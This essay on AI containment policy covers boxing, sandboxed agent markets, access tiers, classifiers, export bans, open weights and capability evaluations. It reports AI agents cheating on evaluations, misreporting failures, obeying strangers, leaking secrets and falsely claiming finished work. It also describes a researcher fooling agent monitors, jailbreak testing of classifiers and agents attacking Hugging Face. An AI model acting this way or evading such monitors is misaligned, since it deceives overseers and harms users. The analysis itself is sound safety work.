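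These models may not have been in a box, but the same papers from a disconnected computer would have led to the same advice. A model's effect does depend on its environment here, since a paper does nothing until somebody acts on it, but this gives a keeper little protection because readers supply the resources themselves. Once the text is public, a box around the model makes no difference. A keeper's main control is over publication, which Anthropic used when it showed the lattice results to several members of the panel two weeks early.

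Mathematics also allows an unusually narrow output. People could write the statement to be proved, let the model search for a proof, and have a proof checker report only whether it had accepted one. Nobody would read anything the model wrote, so it couldn't persuade anyone, but people could still trust the answer as long as the checker was sound. They would have to think of the right question first, and they would learn that a scheme was weak without learning why. Knowing that it was weak might still be enough to make its designers abandon it.

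### A network-security agent

An agent can find flaws in a program from inside a box, because it needs only a copy of the program, some tools and time. It can then send out a list of what it found. Defending a live network, however, requires current records, because an old copy of the network won't show a new intruder. The agent may also need the authority to disconnect a machine within seconds. If a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit of a fast defender is lost.

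Somebody has to review even the offline agent's output as an action, because a proposed repair that is only text when it leaves the box may soon be part of a running program. If an agent writes 1,000 repairs a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 250 hours a day, or more than 30 full-time reviewers. Owners will be tempted to check less carefully, especially if the first few hundred repairs are good.

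A cybersecurity agent is the agent most likely to understand the weaknesses of its own box. Isolation removes its targets, but its knowledge of how to attack them remains in the weights. The ability its keepers have most reason to fear therefore depends little on the environment during use. They can reasonably box an agent that searches for flaws, provided they secure the box more carefully than ordinary office software. An agent that defends live systems can't do its job in full isolation, so the practical question is which machines it may access and which of its actions people can reverse.

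### An adviser to a biology laboratory

Suppose a laboratory uses a model without internet access to plan experiments. The staff give it papers, carry out its suggestions and type in the results. Being offline causes some delay but hardly weakens the model as an adviser, because the staff bring it the information it needs and do the physical work.

Boxing can't separate useful advice from harmful advice, because both reach the same people through the same channel. Checking advice is also harder than checking mathematics, because no program can confirm that a procedure is safe the way Lean confirms a proof, and often the only complete test is to carry it out. The staff can still compare a suggestion with independent references, ask a second expert, and require separate approval for dangerous materials. These measures apply to the outside resources and would be just as useful if the adviser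 were online.

Limiting the adviser to narrow answers can sometimes help. If the staff list the possible causes of a disease, the adviser can pick one out with a few yes-or-no answers, which leave it little room to manipulate anyone. This protects honest staff from a deceptive adviser, but it does much less against a dishonest staff member asking the questions.

Bostrom considered limiting what such a system knows. The example in IEET's summary is an AI with data only on peptides, short chains of the chemical units that make up proteins. Bostrom doubted that its knowledge would stay narrow, since data about one subject can imply facts about others. The protein models described earlier offer modest support for this doubt, because they regained some ability with viral proteins after training only on proteins from other organisms. Even if its knowledge did stay narrow, an adviser that knew only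 about peptides would be of little use to most laboratories.

### Partial isolation

Few of the systems people want to use can function in a sealed box, so much of the practical work is on partial isolation. Tomašev and colleagues propose it for markets in which AI agents buy and sell services. The agents would operate in a sandbox separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A fully sealed, or impermeable, sandbox would give the strongest protection but make a less realistic market. In a *permeable* one, designers define every channel in advance, then monitor and control what passes through it. Agents get outside data through approved services instead of browsing freely, and people check payments, messages and code before these take effect outside.

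Tomašev and colleagues call the central difficulty the "leakage problem". The market is valuable only because it affects the real world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let something harmful out. They admit that human checking may fail if agents produce more requests than people can examine, or learn to manipulate the reviewers. They therefore also propose automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges. If agents suddenly start trading much faster, for example, the system might limit those agents' trading rate or, in a severe case, pause all non-essential activity.

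Several layers of protection can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, all three miss only one in 1,000. If they share the same flaw, all three could still miss one in ten. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of isolation instead of several products of the same kind.

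Keepers can also cut links between agents. Dividing 1,200 agents into 12 separate groups of 100 reduces the number of pairs that can communicate from 719,400 to 59,400, or by about 92%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing agents by function as well. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call one that has access to data, so no single breach would combine both powers. Each agent would also have its own sandbox, and none would know how the monitoring works.

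Nobody has tested the whole scheme. Its designers recognise that safety checks take time and computation, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that skip them unless the market rewards certified safety.

If agents have all read the same material, separating them from one another may take less away from them than cutting them off from the outside. But separation can fail, as it did in the July 2026 incident, and it has to cover everything the agents share. Some agents will leave each other messages in a shared folder, so blocking direct messages while leaving shared storage open only slows their communication.

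## Access restrictions: limiting the model, the tools or the users

Most developers rent out their models rather than isolating them, so they have to decide what each customer can do with them. For example, the developer of an agent that searches software for security flaws can keep the weights on its own servers, so that nobody else can run or alter the model. It can also vet its customers and program the servers to refuse some requests. Other companies, such as those that sell laboratory supplies or computing power, can withhold the tools and outside resources that a harmful project would need. If capability is spread over the whole system, each limit covers only one part of it, and a user may be able to replace that part.

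### Structured access

Much of today's practice follows an idea from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which was written when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was the main example. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but people can use the model without having the weights. The developer therefore keeps the weights and lets users send requests to the model. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits, or from training a copy on its answers.

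Publishing only part of a model doesn't work nearly as well. In 2019 Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online got the offensive replies along with the rest. Shevlane argues that no amount of published information lets people do only the good things.

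A use control can be part of the model or part of the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training text, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. The second method leaves the medical knowledge in place for everyone else, and the developer can change the rule later. But the developer sees only what passes through its servers, not the user's scaffold, other models or laboratory.

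### Filtering requests to a served model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. The classifiers also looked for *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

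The company deliberately set the classifiers to flag many probably harmless requests, so someone who found a small gap in them would usually gain only a harmless answer. Participants in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, though, made progress towards one in a brief test.

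Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nearly all of those could be false alarms. Suppose the classifiers flagged 50,000 of a million sessions, which is 5%. If 100 of the million were malicious and all 100 were flagged, 99.8% of the flagged sessions would still belong to people who meant no harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected some legitimate scientific and security work to go to the weaker model.

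Biologists lost the most from the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a block that sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% and let through most questions about health and education. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Beneficial and dangerous research are hard to tell apart in these fields. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

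Safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by agents, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

A filter is less effective against a project split into many ordinary-looking requests. In a scaffold like Niels Provos's, each agent sees only the material for its own step, so there may be no single request that reveals the purpose of the whole job. A user can also give some of the steps to another company's model. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This gives its business customers less privacy, and Anthropic still can't see requests sent to other companies' models.

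### Vetting users

Anthropic had been stricter in April with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give the model to large firms such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and repair flaws, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for the computing. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

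This is an example of *staged release*, in which a few trusted users get a model before everybody else. Its main benefit is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws. An attacker needs an unrepaired flaw as well as a model, so each repair helps the defenders no matter which model the attacker has. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which gives a rough idea of how long the defenders had.

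That time helps little if nobody fixes the flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that software makers had patched almost none of the software flaws covered in Anthropic's progress report. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the tests described earlier don't settle that question.

OpenAI decided to admit more people through a vetting programme. It started the programme in February, as described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and added higher tiers in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The current version, called Daybreak, has two tiers above the standard service.

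| Tier | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol and earlier general models | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Anyone | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Only with a further approval |

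Customers may not pass this access on to their own customers, and the extra permissions stay off until an administrator turns them on. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October it replaced the single Glasswing group with three tiers for security professionals, and it has a separate programme for the life sciences.

Vetting lets a company offer more to users with a good reason to ask, but it depends on every person who can reach an approved account. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had used Mythos Preview, in part because one member worked for a contractor. An access tier also gives the same permission to everyone in it, though a security team with a good scaffold, private code and years of experience can do far more with that permission than a beginner can.

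People who can't easily prove that they deserve trust lose out under these restrictions. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can apply for Blue but not Red. Shevlane considers the objection that such restrictions concentrate power among developers. He replies that free copying lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that public rules on access would give more people a say. This is a reasonable case for regulation, but it does little to answer the objection while companies set the rules themselves.

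### The US government's role

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before other trusted partners receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A classified test of cyber capability determines which models are covered. The process is officially voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

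Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Other models could do this too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the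 Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding more often. The ban had also encouraged competitors. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the ban and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. GLM-5.2 was far worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, the ability that worried the government most, but Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to withhold that ability from the public.

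Export law is also poorly suited to hosted models. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that a hosted model's weights never leave the United States, and that users abroad get only access to its capabilities.

Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want such limits to become the long-term default, and warns that they could help Chinese rivals. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed.

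Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants public rules and court review. Without them, he says, an administration could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. His later *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government still had not published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

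### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, so it has to build any limits into the file before release. Shevlane lists methods such as making the model fail if anyone changes its weights, or training it to work well only with a secret key, but he calls control on users' own hardware "an uphill struggle". Filtering the training text also helps, but anyone who has the missing text can easily undo the filtering.

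A decision to publish can also go out of date, because the released model *m* stays the same while other people keep improving the scaffold *s*, the tools *t* and the data *d*. Suppose a developer publishes a model because it scores 42% on a test of some dangerous skill, below the developer's safety limit of 50%. A year later somebody writes a better scaffold, and the same model scores 78%. Opus 4.5 made exactly this gain on CORE-Bench, a harmless test, from a change of scaffold. The developer of a served model could respond by adding a classifier or withdrawing the model, but the developer of a published model can't. Shevlane warned in 2022 that a technology's effects may depend on complementary technologies that change over time.

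Developers can allow for this by testing a model with fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, then publishing the weights only if the score is still far below the limit. But the margin has to cover scaffolds that nobody has written yet, so its size is partly a guess. A developer could also serve a model for several months and study what customers build around it before publishing the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version. This was a crude way to reduce misuse, because the smaller versions were worse at everything.

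The June ban also showed why people want open weights. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Nobody could have switched off a model they had already downloaded. Researchers can also examine and modify an open model without asking its developer.

American law may make it difficult to restrict the publication of model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech, but thinks that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right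 chokepoints.

### Scarce complements

Limits can apply to anything that a harmful project needs and can't easily replace. Shevlane gives the example of laboratories that make DNA sequences to order, which can check each sequence and customer before they fill the order. The same check applies whether the design came from Mythos, a downloaded model or a textbook, so it also covers models that nobody has built yet. It should cause little trouble for most honest customers, because most research doesn't involve dangerous sequences.

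The main weakness of screening is that some suppliers don't do it. If 90% of suppliers screen their orders and a buyer with a forbidden order tries suppliers at random, the chance of reaching one that doesn't screen within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If suppliers report refusals, the buyer will probably attract attention first, since the first attempt has a 90% chance of being refused. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt. Buyers may also come to own machines that make DNA, and Shevlane cites calls for manufacturers to build locks into them.

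Computing power is another scarce complement. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and a large data centre is hard to hide. As Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, both the Biden and Trump administrations restricted exports of AI chips to China.

A shortage of chips hinders training a model much more than running it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text, and writing a token takes roughly two per weight. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The finished model could write a billion tokens with about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/45,000 as many. A group with few chips may therefore be able to run a copy of such a model even if it can't train one. It would struggle to match the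 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once for the Navier–Stokes problem.

Better methods also make a limit on training computation less effective over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of skill to a third each year, a group would need only a 27th as much after three years. Another way around the limit is to use a small model in a strong scaffold, at least for finding software flaws.

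In terms of the complements formula, this kind of control works when ρ is low for the harmful job. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and someone to handle them, so screening supplies can help even when a capable model is public. Attacking a computer network takes little more than a computer and a connection to the target, so protection depends more on limiting the model and its users, and on repairing the software. A system that looks for weaknesses in a published encryption scheme needs almost nothing from outside, so withholding supplies hardly affects it.

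Restricting a resource disrupts more legitimate work when the resource has many uses. Screening for dangerous DNA affects a narrow group of researchers, who may have to wait for approval. A shortage of chips slows medical research, weather forecasting and other work that depends on them.

### Rules for models, systems and companies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a training-computation threshold for general-purpose models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, regulators presume that it poses *systemic risk*, and its developer has extra duties, including testing and reporting. The model in the example above, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall just below the threshold.

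A threshold like this is easy to apply because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and most small developers can ignore the rule. But training compute describes only the model. Suppose a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on some task. With that scaffold, the example model would perform the task as well as a model trained with nine times the threshold, but its training compute would stay the same. EU regulators can also designate a model below the threshold, but this helps only if they notice the model. The threshold also creates extra work for developers of large models that pose little danger.

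The American order tests for cyber capability, which is closer to what matters. But the test is secret, which leaves developers unsure whether the rule covers them, and its results depend on the scaffold the testers use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls the definition of a covered model the hardest part of the order to carry out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

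Other rules apply to a deployed system, meaning a model together with its scaffold, tools and purpose. The AI Act, for example, has special rules for software that ranks job applicants, whichever model it uses. This approach fits best with the evidence that performance depends on the whole system. Fable and Mythos share weights, but a rule for deployed systems could treat them differently. The drawback is the extra work. If 10,000 businesses build products on one model, one review of the model becomes 10,000 reviews of products, and any new tool or model update might require another review. Small businesses would have to do much of this work. If a network of agents has many owners, it might also be unclear who is responsible for it.

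A rule can also apply to the company. California's 2025 law on advanced AI places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue limit spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous system from these duties. Rules on companies can cover their security and the models they use only internally. A rule that took effect only when a product went on sale would have come too late in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's own evaluations attacked Hugging Face.

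Someone who downloads a published model and builds a private agent around it might escape all three kinds of rule, because that person does no training run large enough to count, sells no product and may not own a company. If the project needs something the person can't make at home, a supplier that screens its orders could still stop it.

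## Testing models alone and testing them with their surroundings

Many access rules depend on test results. Before publishing a model's weights, for example, a developer needs to know whether the model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon, even with scaffolds and tools the developer has never seen. A safety test therefore has to establish an upper limit on what the model could do in any surroundings where it is likely to be used.

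In the notation used earlier, that limit is the largest value of *f*(*m*, *s*, *t*, *a*, *d*) over every likely combination of scaffold, tools, other agents and data. The best recorded score is only a lower bound on it. Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it once, but showing that it can't is harder, because a failure may only mean that they chose the wrong scaffold or stopped too early.

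Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 3% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success (0.97¹⁰), but an attacker who makes 100 has a 95% chance of at least one. The failures may matter little to the attacker if it is obvious when an attempt has worked.

### Why an isolated test can score a model too low

Too little computing is a common reason that tests understate what a model can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model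 was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

The same model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the office computers, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment. A later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

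A model tested alone also lacks partners and any tools that people will build later. Gemini 4 Argon did worse than two other models when the copies worked separately, but overtook them when the copies had a message board. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench.

Testing skills one at a time can hide a sudden improvement in the whole job. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack in about 60%. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it may help explain some recent results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of two OpenAI models on 226 separate challenges built on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.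 On AISI's hardest simulated network, where a model must do everything in sequence, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

### Why it can also make a model look too useful

Test designers like tasks that a computer can grade, and those tend to be the tasks that models do best. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A test that only checks whether a program works does not measure these skills, all of which an attacker on a defended network needs.

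Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's skill at the intended task, though the run may reveal a different skill that matters for containment. Automatic graders can also reject valid solutions, as they did on CORE-Bench.

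Many test networks also lack defenders. In The Last Ones, nobody responded to the intrusion, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A test may understate what a model could do with a better scaffold and also overstate what it could do against an alert security team. These errors have different causes and don't cancel out, and nobody can work out their sizes from the score alone.

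### How to elicit a model's full ability

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation recommend sorting failures into those that come from a real lack of ability and those with a cause that somebody could easily remove. A thorough effort built around this idea goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe the danger. Decide who might misuse the model or how it might act by itself, and list the skill, money, tools and time available in each case.
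2. Obtain a version of the model that seldom refuses. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked this time, and conceals whether the model has the skill.
3. Split the tasks into a practice set and a final set, so that the scaffold doesn't end up fitted to the final questions.
4. Try several scaffolds and sets of tools on the practice tasks, including the scaffold that the developer trained the model to use.
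5. Read the records of failed runs. Repair broken tools, misread requests and time limits that stopped promising work, then repeat until further changes bring little improvement.
6. Fine-tune the model on similar tasks if a likely attacker could do so.
7. Run the final tasks many times, with different limits on computing, and plot the score against the limit. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test hasn't found the model's best performance.
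8. Check the successes for cheating and the remaining failures for removable causes.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. Reviewers read the 55 failures and find three refusals, three timeouts and two failures caused by broken tools. If they count these eight as successes, the score becomes 53. That may be too generous, because the model might have failed some of those tasks anyway. But a safety test needs an upper limit, so it makes sense to count doubtful cases as successes.

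All of this takes skilled work, and testers often have only a few days before a release, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

### What the written standards ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation. This elicitation has to match both what realistic misusers could manage and how the model is expected to be used, given the products the developers plan to build around it and the known uses of similar models. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

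The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that capability tests should approximate everything an adversary could get from the model, by using a version that rarely refuses, the highest settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise called for testers to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to allow for an attacker's scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts.

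AISI's reports, which set no rules for companies, show how a government tester has changed its practice. In April, AISI said that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It planned to build harder ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Its next major test included better security, but still no human defenders.

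All these documents treat the surroundings as important, but they give weaker guidance on how much effort is enough. "State of the art" is sensibly a moving standard, but regulators can enforce it only if they know what other testers have achieved. Testers can also match the scaffolds attackers use today much more easily than they can predict which ones attackers will use in a year. A developer that tests its own model has little commercial reason to keep testing once it gets a reassuring score.

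### AISI's network test

AISI published the results of its harder test on 1 December 2026. The simulated network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of earlier networks had planted a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

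Three OpenAI models attempted the network without human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its test networks before. Withholding ready-made hacking tools from such a model may do less to contain it than expected, because the model can write replacements.

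Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several features that made the attack easier than a real one. AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. Automatic security controls were running, but no security team monitored the network or responded, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The results are good evidence that the models could move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

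Other features also affected how hard the test was. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up recent flaws or download tools. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to navigate but fewer ways in. For example, there is nobody to trick with a false email. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

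The minimum level of capability is already high. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level of concern. One criterion is whether a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and AISI's results support the rating. The test does not show how the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, would perform against an alert defender. That depends on the whole system and will differ from one company network to the next.

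A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and with modest effort managed to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to escape the monitors. Because this kind of test measures the containment rather than the model, its results may also apply to future models, provided that their reasoning stays readable.

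### Real work at Epoch AI

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. For the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

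In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), reviewers graded the models' work by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the required items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one.

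The November round tested six models, including two newer ones, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of results on many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. So even the models with the best benchmark scores could not do this work unaided.

Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test challenging, but it biases the average score, which then understates how much of the original work AI can do. The study also allowed only a single attempt without feedback, whereas in a normal office a colleague would have pointed out the crowded chart.

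These results offer little reassurance for a safety decision, because a model can be too unreliable to employ and still be dangerous, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results at Epoch and AISI suggest. An employer needs good work nearly every time and needs someone to find and fix the errors, while an attacker may need only one success and can discard the failures.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

When people would carry out the harmful act, the important number is *uplift*, which is how much the model improves their results. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing the groups.

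In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial tested only written plans, and each group had about ten people or fewer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a larger trial, followed 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks as they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference could have been due to chance.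 When the tasks were combined, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The two trials used different people, tasks and scoring, so the gap between their results is not a clean measurement. The gap does fit dependence in effect, since a better plan doesn't give a beginner steady hands or a feel for whether cells are healthy. AI may still help beginners in the laboratory. The plausible range includes a large benefit, so few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a modest change, and the models date from the middle of 2025. Trials like this take so long that newer models are usually available by the time the results are.

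Software trials have had a similar problem. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, which is a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates of uplift. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, though the estimate ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. By then, many programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the result understates the benefit. As a tool becomes normal, researchers find it harder to recruit people who will work without it.

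### What embedded tests cost

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to repeat a realistic test. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to provoke failures in six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. The paper describes 11 cases, in which agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information and reported finishing jobs they had not finished. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

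An isolated test would probably have missed most of these failures, because they arose from the combination of memory, tools and several people with different rights. But nobody could repeat the test exactly, because the researchers repaired much of the setup by hand, scheduled jobs often failed to start, and the team upgraded the agents' software halfway through. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions, so a researcher in the second week was testing a different system from the one a colleague had tested in the first. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, on separate chat servers, which makes it hard to compare the models. Shapira and colleagues intended to discover kinds of failure, and one clear example is enough for that. Estimating how often a failure happens would take many runs from the same starting point.

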